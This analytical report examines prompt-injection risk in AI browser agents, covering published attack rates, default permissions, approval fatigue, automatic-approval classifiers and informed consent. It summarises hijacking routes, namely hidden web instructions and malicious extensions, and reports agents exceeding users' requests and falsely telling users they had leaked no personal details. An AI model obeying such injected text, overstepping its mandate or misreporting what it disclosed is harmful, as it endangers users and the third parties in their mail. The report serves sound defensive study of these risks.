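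The zero attack rate also applies only when automatic approval is on. Users who turn it off to approve each action themselves still have the detectors, but neither the Opus 5 card nor the August announcement gives a browser attack rate for Opus 5 in that setting.

### What a score of zero can show

In the browser test, Opus 5's score of zero successful attacks out of 129 with automatic approval on is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any true success rate up to about 2.3 per cent for similar attacks. If the true rate were 2.3 per cent, the chance that 129 independent attacks would all fail would be 0.977 to the power of 129, or about 5 per cent.

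Anthropic made ten attempts at each scenario, and if all 1,290 attempts were independent, the ceiling would fall to about 0.23 per cent. But repeated attempts at the same scenario are probably not fully independent. In the screen-control test, every success against Opus 5 came from one scenario, which is a good reason to prefer the more cautious figure. Both ceilings assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

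Small numbers of failures also make it hard to rank products that do well. If Fable 5, with its 0.3 per cent rate in August, also faced 1,290 attempts, it failed about four times, while Opus 5 never failed. Even if the two models were equally resistant, chance alone would put all four failures on one model about one time in eight, so customers shouldn't choose between them on that basis.

### How many attacks a user meets

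Even an accurate success rate gives only the chance that a single attack works. The risk over a year also depends on how many attacks the agent encounters. If the agent encounters *n* attacks and each independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At Fable 5's rate of 0.3 per cent, a user whose agent meets one attack a year has a 0.3 per cent chance of a hijacking that year. If the agent meets one a week, the chance is 1 − 0.997<sup>52</sup>, or about 14 per cent. The table compares this with the two browser results for Opus 4.5.

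| Success rate per attack | One attack a year | One a month | One a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 4% | 14% |
| 1.4% | 1.4% | 16% | 52% |
| 16.7% | 17% | 89% | Over 99% |

The attack success rate is more than fifty times as high for the least resistant of these agents as for the most resistant. But someone who uses the most resistant agent and meets an attack every week runs about the same yearly risk as someone who uses the least resistant and meets one a year.

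Companies that publish attack success rates don't publish how many attacks their users' agents encounter, and that number must vary enormously. An agent that works only on a firm's internal dashboards might go for years without encountering one, while an agent that reads every message sent to a shop's public address might encounter many. The number will also change, because criminals have more reason to write instructions targeting agents as more people use them. Even an accurate count from last year could therefore be too low.

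If a million users each face one attack, a 0.3 per cent attack success rate means about 3,000 hijacked agents. If each user faces one attack a week, about 145,000 of them will have an agent hijacked at least once in a year.

These calculations treat attacks as independent, but the same message sent to thousands of inboxes might work in nearly all of them or hardly any. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several model families. A company could therefore go for months with almost no hijackings, then have thousands in a day, and still have the same average rate as a company whose hijackings are spread evenly over the year.

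Some people in the industry think a 1 per cent rate is intolerable at any realistic level of exposure. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) writes that when an agent has full access to a user's bank, email and work systems, "even a 1% vulnerability rate represents unacceptable risk". Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent and so isn't hostile to the technology, but the paper promotes the company's own approach, which gives agents specialised tools and enforces limits in ordinary code.

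Vardanyan's claim is too strong as a general rule. An agent that met one attack every ten years and obeyed 1 per cent of attacks would be hijacked about once in a thousand years. But hardly anyone can be confident that their agent will meet so few attacks, and refusing to connect a bank account at a 1 per cent rate seems sensible for a user who doesn't know how many to expect.

### Attacks outside the companies' tests

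Reports of real thefts would show whether the laboratory figures reflect the risk users run, but most of the cases the press covered in the summer of 2026 were demonstrations by researchers.

In June, the security firm LayerX got AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six tools LayerX tested leaked data, and most of the vendors hadn't fixed the problem by the end of the month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and Claude for Chrome was among the targets (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered a demonstration that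 affected agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

LayerX's six failures out of six and Anthropic's zero out of 129 measure different things. LayerX showed that an attack could work on each of the six products, which gives little idea of how often attacks succeed in general. Anthropic measured how often a particular collection of attacks worked on its own product. The companies also have different incentives, since a security firm gets attention by breaking products, while an agent company gains from showing that its product is hard to break.

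The September demonstration also reached the agent by a different route, malicious browser extensions, whereas Anthropic's browser test uses instructions hidden in web content. An agent could resist every attack in that test and still be vulnerable to a malicious extension. Attack success rates also leave out harm that occurs without an attacker, such as the leaks between sites that Wang and colleagues found.

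Well-documented losses by ordinary customers are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that such losses are rare. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to look only at an agent's final reply, and that the full record of its actions is often too long and complicated for a person to check. In one of their scenarios, a hijacked agent marks an email about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary for the user. A user who missed the deadline would probably blame a careless agent and not suspect an attacker.

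The companies know more than they publish. Anthropic says the attacks it uses for training come partly from "real-world monitoring", which suggests it has found hostile instructions in actual use. It doesn't say how many it has found or whether any worked.

### Figures that customers could compare

Many products have no published attack rate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public documents on 30 prominent agents, including five browser agents, as of the end of 2025. The researchers found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information. Companies had four weeks to submit corrections, but fewer than a quarter had responded at all by publication. OpenAI and others have since disclosed more, but customers still can't compare the main browser agents.

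Attack rates would be comparable only if every company's product were tested under the same rules and in the way people normally use it. Each new model would also need its own test, because a newer model isn't always safer. Without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time in the browser test described in the Opus 4.8 card. In what appears to be the same test, attacks on its successor, Mythos 5, succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time.

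Customers would also need to know how bad the successful attacks were. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time in trivial ways may be safer than one that fails 0.1 per cent of the time by forwarding the user's whole inbox. Anthropic called the August successes "low-severity" without defining the term or giving examples. A useful report would give separate rates for attacks that moved money, exposed private messages, destroyed files or only wasted the user's time.

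Companies could show how often their agents encounter attacks by publishing the number per million pages or emails, much as road-safety agencies divide deaths by the distance people drive. Their detectors already flag suspicious content, so they could start by counting those flags. The count would be imperfect because detectors raise false alarms and miss some attacks, and the attacks they miss are the most likely to succeed. A company could estimate how many it had missed by rescanning a sample of old pages with a newer detector, if its privacy commitments allowed it to keep those pages.

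Users can estimate their risk from a published attack rate if they also know how often their agent will be attacked and how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose an agent faces ten attacks a year, 0.3 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs the user $2,000 on average. The expected loss is $60 a year, which the user can weigh against the time the agent saves. If the agent faces one attack a year, the expected loss is $6. It is harder to put a dollar value on the privacy of an inbox, but the expected number of leaks would still be informative.

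Counts of confirmed hijackings would help check these estimates. If a company's figures implied 3,000 hijackings a year but it had confirmed only two, either its estimate was too high or it was missing nearly all of them. Companies would also have to explain how they looked for victims, because otherwise the company that looked least carefully could appear safest.

Outside testers could then run the same attacks against every product. Gray Swan's work comes closest to this. Its competition hid the models' names from participants so they couldn't single out a company they disliked. The competition isn't fully independent, because AI companies helped sponsor it and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors. Gray Swan also gives each company the data on attacks against its own models, which could help the company prepare for the next test as well as fix weaknesses.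 Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold a competition with new scenarios every quarter, which should reduce this problem.

Criminals don't need published attack rates to find the weakest product, though a company might object that publishing all this would tell them which one to attack. Anyone can subscribe to several browser agents and try attacks on them until one succeeds. Ordinary customers have neither the skill nor the time to do the same. Some details should certainly stay private, such as the text of attacks that still work.

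## Whether default permissions and approval prompts give users a real choice

A user who can't work out the risk from a published attack rate can still reduce it by keeping an agent away from some sites or making it ask before it acts. All the main browser agents offer some control of this kind. But most people keep the default settings, so the company that sets the default permissions largely decides how much risk users take.

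In 2011, the usability researcher Jared Spool described how his firm had asked Microsoft Word users to send in their settings files. Of the several hundred who did, fewer than 5 per cent had changed any settings. Word came with automatic saving turned off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, but users assumed that Microsoft had a good reason for it.

Spool's survey was informal, but browsers show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. When Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he noted that Bing handled about 80 per cent of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. Google dominated search almost everywhere else. Some Edge users may prefer Microsoft's products, but Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default in other companies' browsers and phones, and it would have had little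 reason to do so if most people changed the default.

People are more willing to change a default that keeps interrupting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. A cautious default may therefore protect people only until they get tired of it, and some will then choose the least safe setting.

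### The current defaults

Most browser agents start logged in wherever the user is. Anyone who wants to avoid this in Edge must delete all cookies or start with a new browser profile, according to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* (August 2026). The exception is a cloud browser that OpenAI offers with most paid ChatGPT plans. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it runs on a remote computer and starts signed out of every site. But once the user signs in to a site, the login stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

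The companies also differ in which sites require approval. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an agent that works in the user's own logged-in browser but asks before using each new site. Copilot's recommended setting, "Balanced", lets it work on popular sites without asking but requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This was already the default in the preview version, according to Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025). A list of trusted sites helps against an obscure page set up by an attacker, but it helps less against hostile email because a trusted mail site also displays messages from strangers.

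Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a plan that the user reviews before the agent starts. The agent also aims to ask before sending messages, submitting forms or changing the user's data. Chrome's safeguard for sensitive sites is firmer than its safeguard for purchases. It checks addresses against a fixed list, so hostile text can't override it. For purchases, Google says only that the agent "will try to pause", as quoted by 9to5Google.

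Accounts conflict on whether Perplexity's Comet asks for approval before acting. *Comet*, an entry in Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index, reports that testers found no situation in which the agent asked for approval. But The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* describes a November 2025 update that was supposed to limit the agent to permissions the user had approved. TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* also describes the agent asking for permission before it acts. The testers may have used an earlier version.

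| Product and date | Logged in at the start? | Blocked or restricted sites | What needs the user's approval | How to tighten or loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, August to November 2026 | Yes | Adult and piracy sites blocked; financial sites need permission | Entering sensitive data, granting authorisations, and actions the automatic check refers to the user | Choose manual approval, or skip all approvals |
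| OpenAI's Codex extension, June 2026 | Yes | Sites the user blocks | Each new site and any use of browsing history | Block sites, or always allow one site or all of them |
| OpenAI's cloud browser, November 2026 | No, but later logins persist | Sites the user blocks | Each new site, and actions such as bookings and payments | Block sites or clear cookies; let software approve sites, or allow them all |
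| Gemini in Chrome, August 2026 | Yes | Sites irrelevant to the task; sensitive financial and health sites need approval | The plan, messages, forms and data changes; the user may have to complete payments | Turn browsing off, or withdraw permission to use saved passwords |
| Copilot in Edge, August 2026 | Yes | Adult and gambling sites blocked; unfamiliar sites need approval | Purchases, bookings, emails and calendar deletions | Choose "Strict" or "Light", or list sites to allow or block |
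| Comet, November 2025 to November 2026 | Yes | Sites an employer restricts | Actions in the browser, since the November 2025 update | Turn off Comet's access to history and sites |

Anthropic has loosened one important default since its 2025 pilot of Claude in Chrome, which blocked financial sites altogether. The extension now asks for permission to open them. In every mode, it is supposed to refuse to make purchases, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

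The companies' advice is much more cautious than their defaults. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the extension for medical information, legal documents or sites containing other people's personal information. Taken literally, this rules out nearly every email inbox, yet the extension will open one by default. Microsoft tells people not to use Copilot for banking, but its default restrictions don't prevent this. If the companies believe their own advice, they could build it into the defaults, which would protect people who never read the help page.

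A setting is also useful only if it works. On 27 November 2026, two Californians sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet kept sending the company the full address of every page they visited after they had turned off its access to their browsing history. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, identifies whether that switch works as the central issue. According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), the plaintiffs call the switch the only control Perplexity offers over this access and say it is on by default. No court has tested these claims, and they concern data collection rather than hijacking. But if they are true, changing the default did little to protect users' browsing data.

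### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts are supposed to give a choice even to users who never open the settings, but decades of experience with security warnings suggest that people often agree without reading them.

In 2009 Joshua Sunshine and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University showed people a warning that their connection to a bank's website might not be secure. About nine in ten Firefox 2 users continued anyway, compared with just over half of Firefox 3 users, whose warning was harder to dismiss. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the permission lists that Android phones then showed people before they installed an app. Only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the list, and 3 per cent of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

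Part of the reason is habituation, the tendency to respond less to something after seeing it repeatedly. In a 2015 brain-scanning study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning.

People do heed some warnings, however. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt published an analysis of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing, but 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. These connection warnings often appeared on harmless sites, so users had some reason to distrust them.

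An agent that asks about every step will mostly ask about harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, up from the 93 per cent it reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These figures alone don't prove that people are careless, because approving a harmless command is the right decision. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. They may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because it looks dangerous, but either way they must have read it.

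Users can watch the agent instead of approving each step. Atlas's "Watch Mode" was meant to ensure that they did so on sensitive sites, and Willison compared it to driver-assistance systems that require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Google still calls monitoring the most important way to protect against risk while using its agent. But people use agents largely to avoid doing the task themselves, and OpenAI advertises that its cloud browser can keep working after the user closes the computer. A user who is away can answer a prompt later but can't stop an action the agent takes without asking.

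Websites have their own approval screens, and *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) found that agents can be led to grant access their task doesn't require.

### Automatic approval in Claude in Chrome

Before August 2026, people who used Claude in Chrome with its recommended settings first approved a plan that described Claude's approach to the task and listed the sites it would use. Claude could then work within the plan, but it had to ask before going beyond it or taking sensitive steps such as downloading a file.

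When Anthropic made the extension generally available that month, it introduced automatic approval, which is the default in the newer side panel. Max and Team subscribers already have this panel, and Pro subscribers are getting it gradually. It doesn't ask users to approve a plan, even if they choose manual approval, so Anthropic has removed the kind of request that Claude Code users seem to examine most carefully.

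Automatic approval uses a safety classifier in addition to the detectors that scan incoming content. The classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for. It might allow Claude to type a reply to an email but block it from sending the rest of the inbox to a stranger. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. If the blocks continue, the extension goes back to asking the user to approve every step.

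Anthropic developed this method for Claude Code, where the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the web pages the agent has read, so hostile text on those pages can't directly influence it. The browser version has less of this protection because its classifier can also use the latest screenshot. The screenshot presumably helps it determine what a click would do, but it might also contain the attacker's instructions.

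Users who dislike automatic approval can easily switch to manual approval from a menu in the side panel, and their choice is saved for future sessions. A third mode turns off both the prompts and the automatic check.

The best argument for the new default is that software catches more dangerous actions than a tired person does. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of them.

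The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Together, the testers and the automatic check would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the check alone.

The result probably exaggerates the difference for a browser agent. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files or money of their own to lose. They also had to judge computer commands, and an ordinary person would more easily recognise the danger in "forward 300 emails to an address you've never used".

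Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour automatic approval, since it reports that business customers who use that mode in Claude Code complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

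Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier account of automatic approval. Its classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, going further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic called the automatic mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It has since improved the classifier but still advises people to stay close or consider manual approval when money or important files are involved.

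Critics can reply that automatic approval moves the important decision from the user to the company, because software then decides both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has consented to it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a programmer had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the existing version. A similar mistake with email might be treating "deal with my inbox" as permission to delete messages.

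Anthropic also decided how cautious the software should be. The classifier's quick first filter blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in testing and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A slower second check, which reviews whatever the filter blocks, cut the blocked harmless actions to 0.4 per cent but raised the missed dangerous actions to 17 per cent. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to avoid most of the interruptions. That may suit a programmer whose files are backed up, but a lawyer with clients' letters in the mailbox might prefer the quick filter alone, an option the extension's menu doesn't offer.

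Anthropic still holds users responsible for Claude's actions, and Google says much the same about Gemini, even for mistakes and unexpected purchases. This is hard to defend when the company's software approved the action without asking the user.

On the evidence so far, automatic approval is probably safer for most people than a long series of prompts. But Anthropic's experiment compared it with a poor alternative. A better design would keep the automatic check and ask users to confirm only when the agent sends files to a new address. It could also ask each user to choose a level of caution at the start, as the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require for purchases.

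### Narrower access

Fixed limits on what an agent can reach, which David C recommends, protect people without asking them to notice anything.

Logged-out operation is the most restrictive option. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes an optional mode in which the agent doesn't use the browser's existing cookies. Willison called it "very smart". It would suit a large share of ordinary tasks, such as comparing flights or finding a plumber, but not email or anything else that requires an account.

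An agent with access to a single site could help with such tasks. If a user lets it into a shop but not a mailbox, a hostile product review can't make it forward any email. This limit protects the user less when the attack comes through the mailbox, because the agent can read the hostile message, find private emails and send them without leaving the site. Read-only access would prevent this. Morales, in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, describes a setting that lets Comet read a site without acting on it. Perplexity provides this setting for administrators of business accounts, but household users would have at least as much use for it.

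Spending limits work well if something other than the agent enforces them. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reports that Gemini should respect a budget set by the user. If that budget is only part of the agent's instructions, an attacker could try to override it. A prepaid card with $200 on it limits the loss to $200, provided the agent can't reach another card or add money to this one. The user then knows the most that a theft could cost, which an attack success rate doesn't show, but the limit doesn't protect private messages.

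Separate accounts can protect messages as well as money. A user could create a second mailbox for deliveries and bookings, give the agent access only to that one, and keep personal letters elsewhere. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. Both take some effort to set up, and people who don't change Word's settings are unlikely to create a second browser profile.

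A company could keep an agent's cookies and logins separate from those in the user's own browser by default, as OpenAI already does with its cloud browser. But logins accumulate in the cloud browser. Someone who signs in to their email to track one parcel may still be signed in weeks later, when the agent opens a malicious page during a search for hotels. OpenAI could reduce this risk by signing the agent out at the end of each task unless the user asks it to stay logged in.

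## Whether consent to a defence that sometimes fails can be informed

Someone who signs an agent in to their email and leaves it there has agreed to something, and people who want users to decide for themselves treat that agreement as a reason for users to live with what goes wrong. Sceptics reply with a short argument:

1. A person's consent justifies exposing them to a risk only if someone told them about the material dangers, they understood these, they were free to refuse, and the risk was theirs to take.
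2. Consent to a browser agent fails at least one of these conditions.
3. So the user's consent can't by itself justify the residual risk.

The conditions about disclosure, understanding and freedom are familiar from medicine. Doctors rarely have to ask whose risk it is, because a patient consents to risks to her own body, but a user who accepts a risk to her inbox also exposes the people who wrote to her. A sceptic who thinks consent is not enough by itself can still accept that it counts for something when users also have other protections.

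### Disclosure and the *Montgomery* case

Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and there was a risk of about 9 to 10 per cent that her son's shoulders would get stuck during the birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because she believed most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and a lack of oxygen left him severely disabled.

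In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that an obstetrician should have told her patient about a risk of vaginal birth. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court rejected an older test that asked what a responsible body of doctors would have disclosed. Doctors know how likely an injury is but have no special authority on which injuries a patient is willing to risk.

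The judgment concerns doctors, and software companies don't owe their users the same duty, but it still describes well what people need to know before a decision is really theirs. By its standard, the risk of prompt injection is clearly material, since most people would want to know that a stranger's email could make their agent forward their whole inbox.

A low attack success rate wouldn't change this. The court wrote that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on how bad the harm is, what the patient stands to gain and what else she could do. It discussed an Australian surgeon who lost a case for not warning a woman, already nearly blind in one eye, that an operation on it had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of blinding the other.

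A company that followed *Montgomery* would give users a rate and also describe the worst plausible result and the alternatives, such as working logged out or using a separate mailbox. It would do this without being asked because, as the court pointed out, people can't ask about a danger they have never heard of. It also couldn't rely on an "I agree" button, since the court refused to accept a routine signature on a consent form as proof that a doctor had explained anything. The agent companies keep their explanations of prompt injection out of the terms users accept, but a few plain sentences on the set-up screen would largely fix that.

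It is harder to answer the objection that attackers can study a defence and find ways around it, which changes the failure rate the user consented to. Patients consent to probabilities all the time, but surgical complications don't adapt to the surgeon's technique. The risk that Montgomery faced would have been much the same six months later. Anthropic's November 2025 extension failed far more often on the harder test nine months later, so a user who had agreed to the first rate hadn't agreed to the second.

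Surgical consent usually covers one operation, while permission for an agent may cover every page it opens for months. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a research agenda, argues that consent for agents can't be static because one request can set off a long series of actions involving other services and agents.

This objection rules out informed consent to a fixed rate of successful attacks, but people can also consent to uncertainty. Patients in early drug trials accept dangers that nobody can yet quantify, and the researchers have to tell them so. An agent company could likewise tell users that it doesn't know how often attacks will succeed next month, and ask for their consent again whenever it learns that the risk has risen sharply. Companies could therefore meet the disclosure condition, though most don't.

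### Reading the terms

A company can disclose a risk without anyone noticing. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read just a small part of it.

Displaying a software licence more prominently barely helps. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler followed 47,399 households across 81 online software shops and found that making a licence more conspicuous made people only about 0.36 per cent more likely to view it. The few who read one were just as likely to buy the software when its terms were harsh.

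For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Its terms would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. 98 per cent of participants missed these clauses.

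Nobody had much at stake in NameDrop, and people may take more care with an agent that can open their bank account. The law doesn't depend on whether they do. Lemley found in *Terms of Use* that every court to consider the question had enforced terms that a user clicked to accept. A click can therefore create a binding contract while showing almost nothing about what the user knew.

### Understanding small probabilities

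Even if a company put its attack success rate on the set-up screen in large type, many people would misjudge it. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) cites a large study of breast-cancer patients, who had every reason to learn their odds and had consulted many sources. Fewer than half understood the survival rates, and fewer than a fifth understood how often the disease comes back.

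Smokers have heard warnings for decades, yet they disagree widely about the danger. In a 1999 survey, researchers asked how many of 100 smokers would die of a smoking-related illness. The right answer was about 50, and Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, calculates that smokers' average answer was 49.5. However, many individual answers were far off, with 34 per cent of smokers saying 33 or fewer and 30 per cent saying 68 or more.

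People seem either to ignore very small risks or to overreact to them. In a 1993 experiment, Gary McClelland and colleagues offered people insurance against a 1 per cent chance of losing money. Many bid nothing, while others bid several times what the cover was worth.

People also respond differently to a risk figure depending on the period it covers. In 1978 Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people were more willing to wear seat belts after hearing the risk of an accident over a lifetime of driving than after hearing the tiny risk of a single trip. An attack success rate resembles the single-trip figure because it gives the danger from one attack, and the user has to work out the danger over a year.

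### What users of agents believe

Research suggests that agent users know there is a risk but not exactly what it is. Users interviewed for *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy protection for web agents, worried about their accounts and passwords, but they were unsure what data the agents collected and hadn't read the policies. *Beyond PII* (2025) reviews earlier studies of chatbots and finds that misunderstandings about how language models work limit people's ability to give informed consent.

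Users may also overrate their ability to notice trouble. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as answering email or choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Beforehand, 75.3 per cent felt confident they could spot problems with AI. Among those who saw a single disclaimer at the start, only 8.6 per cent noticed anything odd, and 2.7 per cent could explain the attack. Only 24 per cent remembered seeing the disclaimer.

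Users can consent to the risk of an attack without being able to recognise one, just as a patient can agree to the risk of infection without being able to diagnose it. But the agent companies' terms make users responsible for supervising the agent, and users who accept that duty because they wrongly expect to catch a hijacking have misunderstood what they are accepting.

Experience may not correct the mistake. *AgentTell* (2026) studied how browser agents give away private facts through their choices on a website. In one session, an agent opened a guide for Premium subscribers, which revealed the user's subscription to the site, and then told the user that it hadn't shared the name of the plan. In 34.5 per cent of the 4,663 recorded sessions with leaks, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed no personal details. The leaks didn't require an attacker to hijack the agent, and a user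 who received such an assurance would trust the agent more.

One reply to this evidence is that people are entitled not to know the risks. The *Montgomery* judges accepted that a patient may decline to discuss them, much as she may ignore the leaflet in a box of medicine, and they wanted the law to treat patients as adults who live with the consequences of their choices. A user who clicks past a warning could be making the same choice. But the patient knows there are risks to discuss, and she is trusting a doctor who has a duty to look after her. A user who has never heard of prompt injection hasn't decided to remain ignorant of it, and the company she has a contract with has disclaimed most of its duties.

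### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think better warnings are mostly a waste of effort. In just three American states, they found several hundred statutes that require businesses or professionals to give people standard information before they make a decision. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, an essay introducing their book of the same name, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

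Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a disclosure succeeds only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies present them clearly, and customers notice, understand and use them. Even intensive efforts can fail at the last stage. In one experiment they describe, researchers posted people an explanation of how health plans paid their doctors, then telephoned to go through it again with quiz questions. Knowledge improved greatly, but most people still couldn't answer more than half of the questions.

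Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure rules do harm by taking the place of better rules. Domínguez de Olazábal sees something similar in Europe's experience with cookie banners. Companies met a reasonable consent requirement with banners that were hard to get through, and people's irritation then became an argument for weakening privacy law. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that policymakers sometimes have to "bite the bullet" and decide which problems need a serious regulatory response. For browser agents, that would mean spending less time on the wording of warnings and more on what the agent can do.

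Bubb, a law professor at New York University, accepts much of their evidence but not their conclusion. He wants researchers to test which disclosures work, and thinks a general presumption against them is as dogmatic as the faith in disclosure it replaces. Some disclosures change behaviour without teaching people much. He cites an estimate that graphic warnings on cigarette packets cut smoking in Canada by 12 to 20 per cent. Calorie counts at Starbucks reduced the calories in an average purchase by 6 per cent, although customers' knowledge of the numbers didn't measurably improve.

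A vivid picture of an emptied inbox might make users of agents more careful in the same way. That would be a good reason to show it, but it wouldn't support the argument from consent. Frightening users into caution doesn't improve their understanding of the risk, so those who carry on regardless haven't given more informed consent than before.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence is also a problem for sceptics. If valid consent requires an understanding that most patients lack, much ordinary surgery is done without valid consent. The best answer is that surgery doesn't depend on consent alone. Licensing, hospital rules and negligence law protect patients who understood very little of what the surgeon told them. Consent to an agent could reasonably play the same limited part if users had comparable protection.

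### Freedom to refuse

The sceptics' argument is weakest, for now, on whether users consent freely. Mail providers, shops and banks still have websites that people can use themselves, so someone who refuses an agent can keep using their account, though it takes more time.

A person who can barely use a mouse is less free to refuse an agent, because the alternative may be asking a relative for help. So is an employee whose manager expects everyone to use one. European data protection authorities generally doubt that workers can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, because the consequences of saying no may be too serious.

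Choices can also disappear gradually. British banks have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015, and many customers who never wanted to bank online now have little alternative. Something similar could happen to websites. Busch's paper for CERRE discusses agents that deal directly with a shop's software without using a screen. If most customers shopped that way, the shop would have less reason to maintain good pages for people.

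Being able to refuse the whole product also gives users only a crude choice. Lady Hale, one of the *Montgomery* judges, wrote that most medical decisions are not a simple yes or no, and that patients need to compare the options. Someone who wants help finding a flight should be able to get it without giving the agent access to their email. Most browser agents allow this only if users change the settings or create a separate profile.

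### A friend's email

Suppose a friend wrote to the user two years ago about a miscarriage. The user now connects an agent to the mailbox, and a hidden instruction makes the agent forward the friend's message to a stranger. Even if the user read and understood every warning and chose freely, the friend was never warned or given a choice, and doesn't know that the agent exists.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that the person who uses an agent "cannot consent on behalf of colleagues, family members, visitors, or bystanders". Their exposure may go well beyond one message. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how assistants affect people other than their users, explains that access to email, calendars and documents can bring together scattered information about everyone the user knows. An agent asked for "everything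 about Anna" could gather in seconds what an intruder reading the same mailbox might take a day to find.

Defenders of the user's choice can reply that the friend took a risk by writing, since anyone who sends a private email knows that people forward messages, leave laptops on trains and pick bad passwords. That reply is fair for ordinary carelessness, but it works less well for a danger the friend had no reason to expect when she wrote, and she can't take the message back now.

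Consent doesn't work at all for people who are only mentioned in other people's messages. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) describes a case in which Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyse their messages for marketing. Alice writes to Bob about Carol, and the provider learns a good deal about Carol, who hasn't consented. For such cases, the EU's data protection supervisor proposed that processing based on users' consent must not harm the rights of other people whose data appears in the messages.

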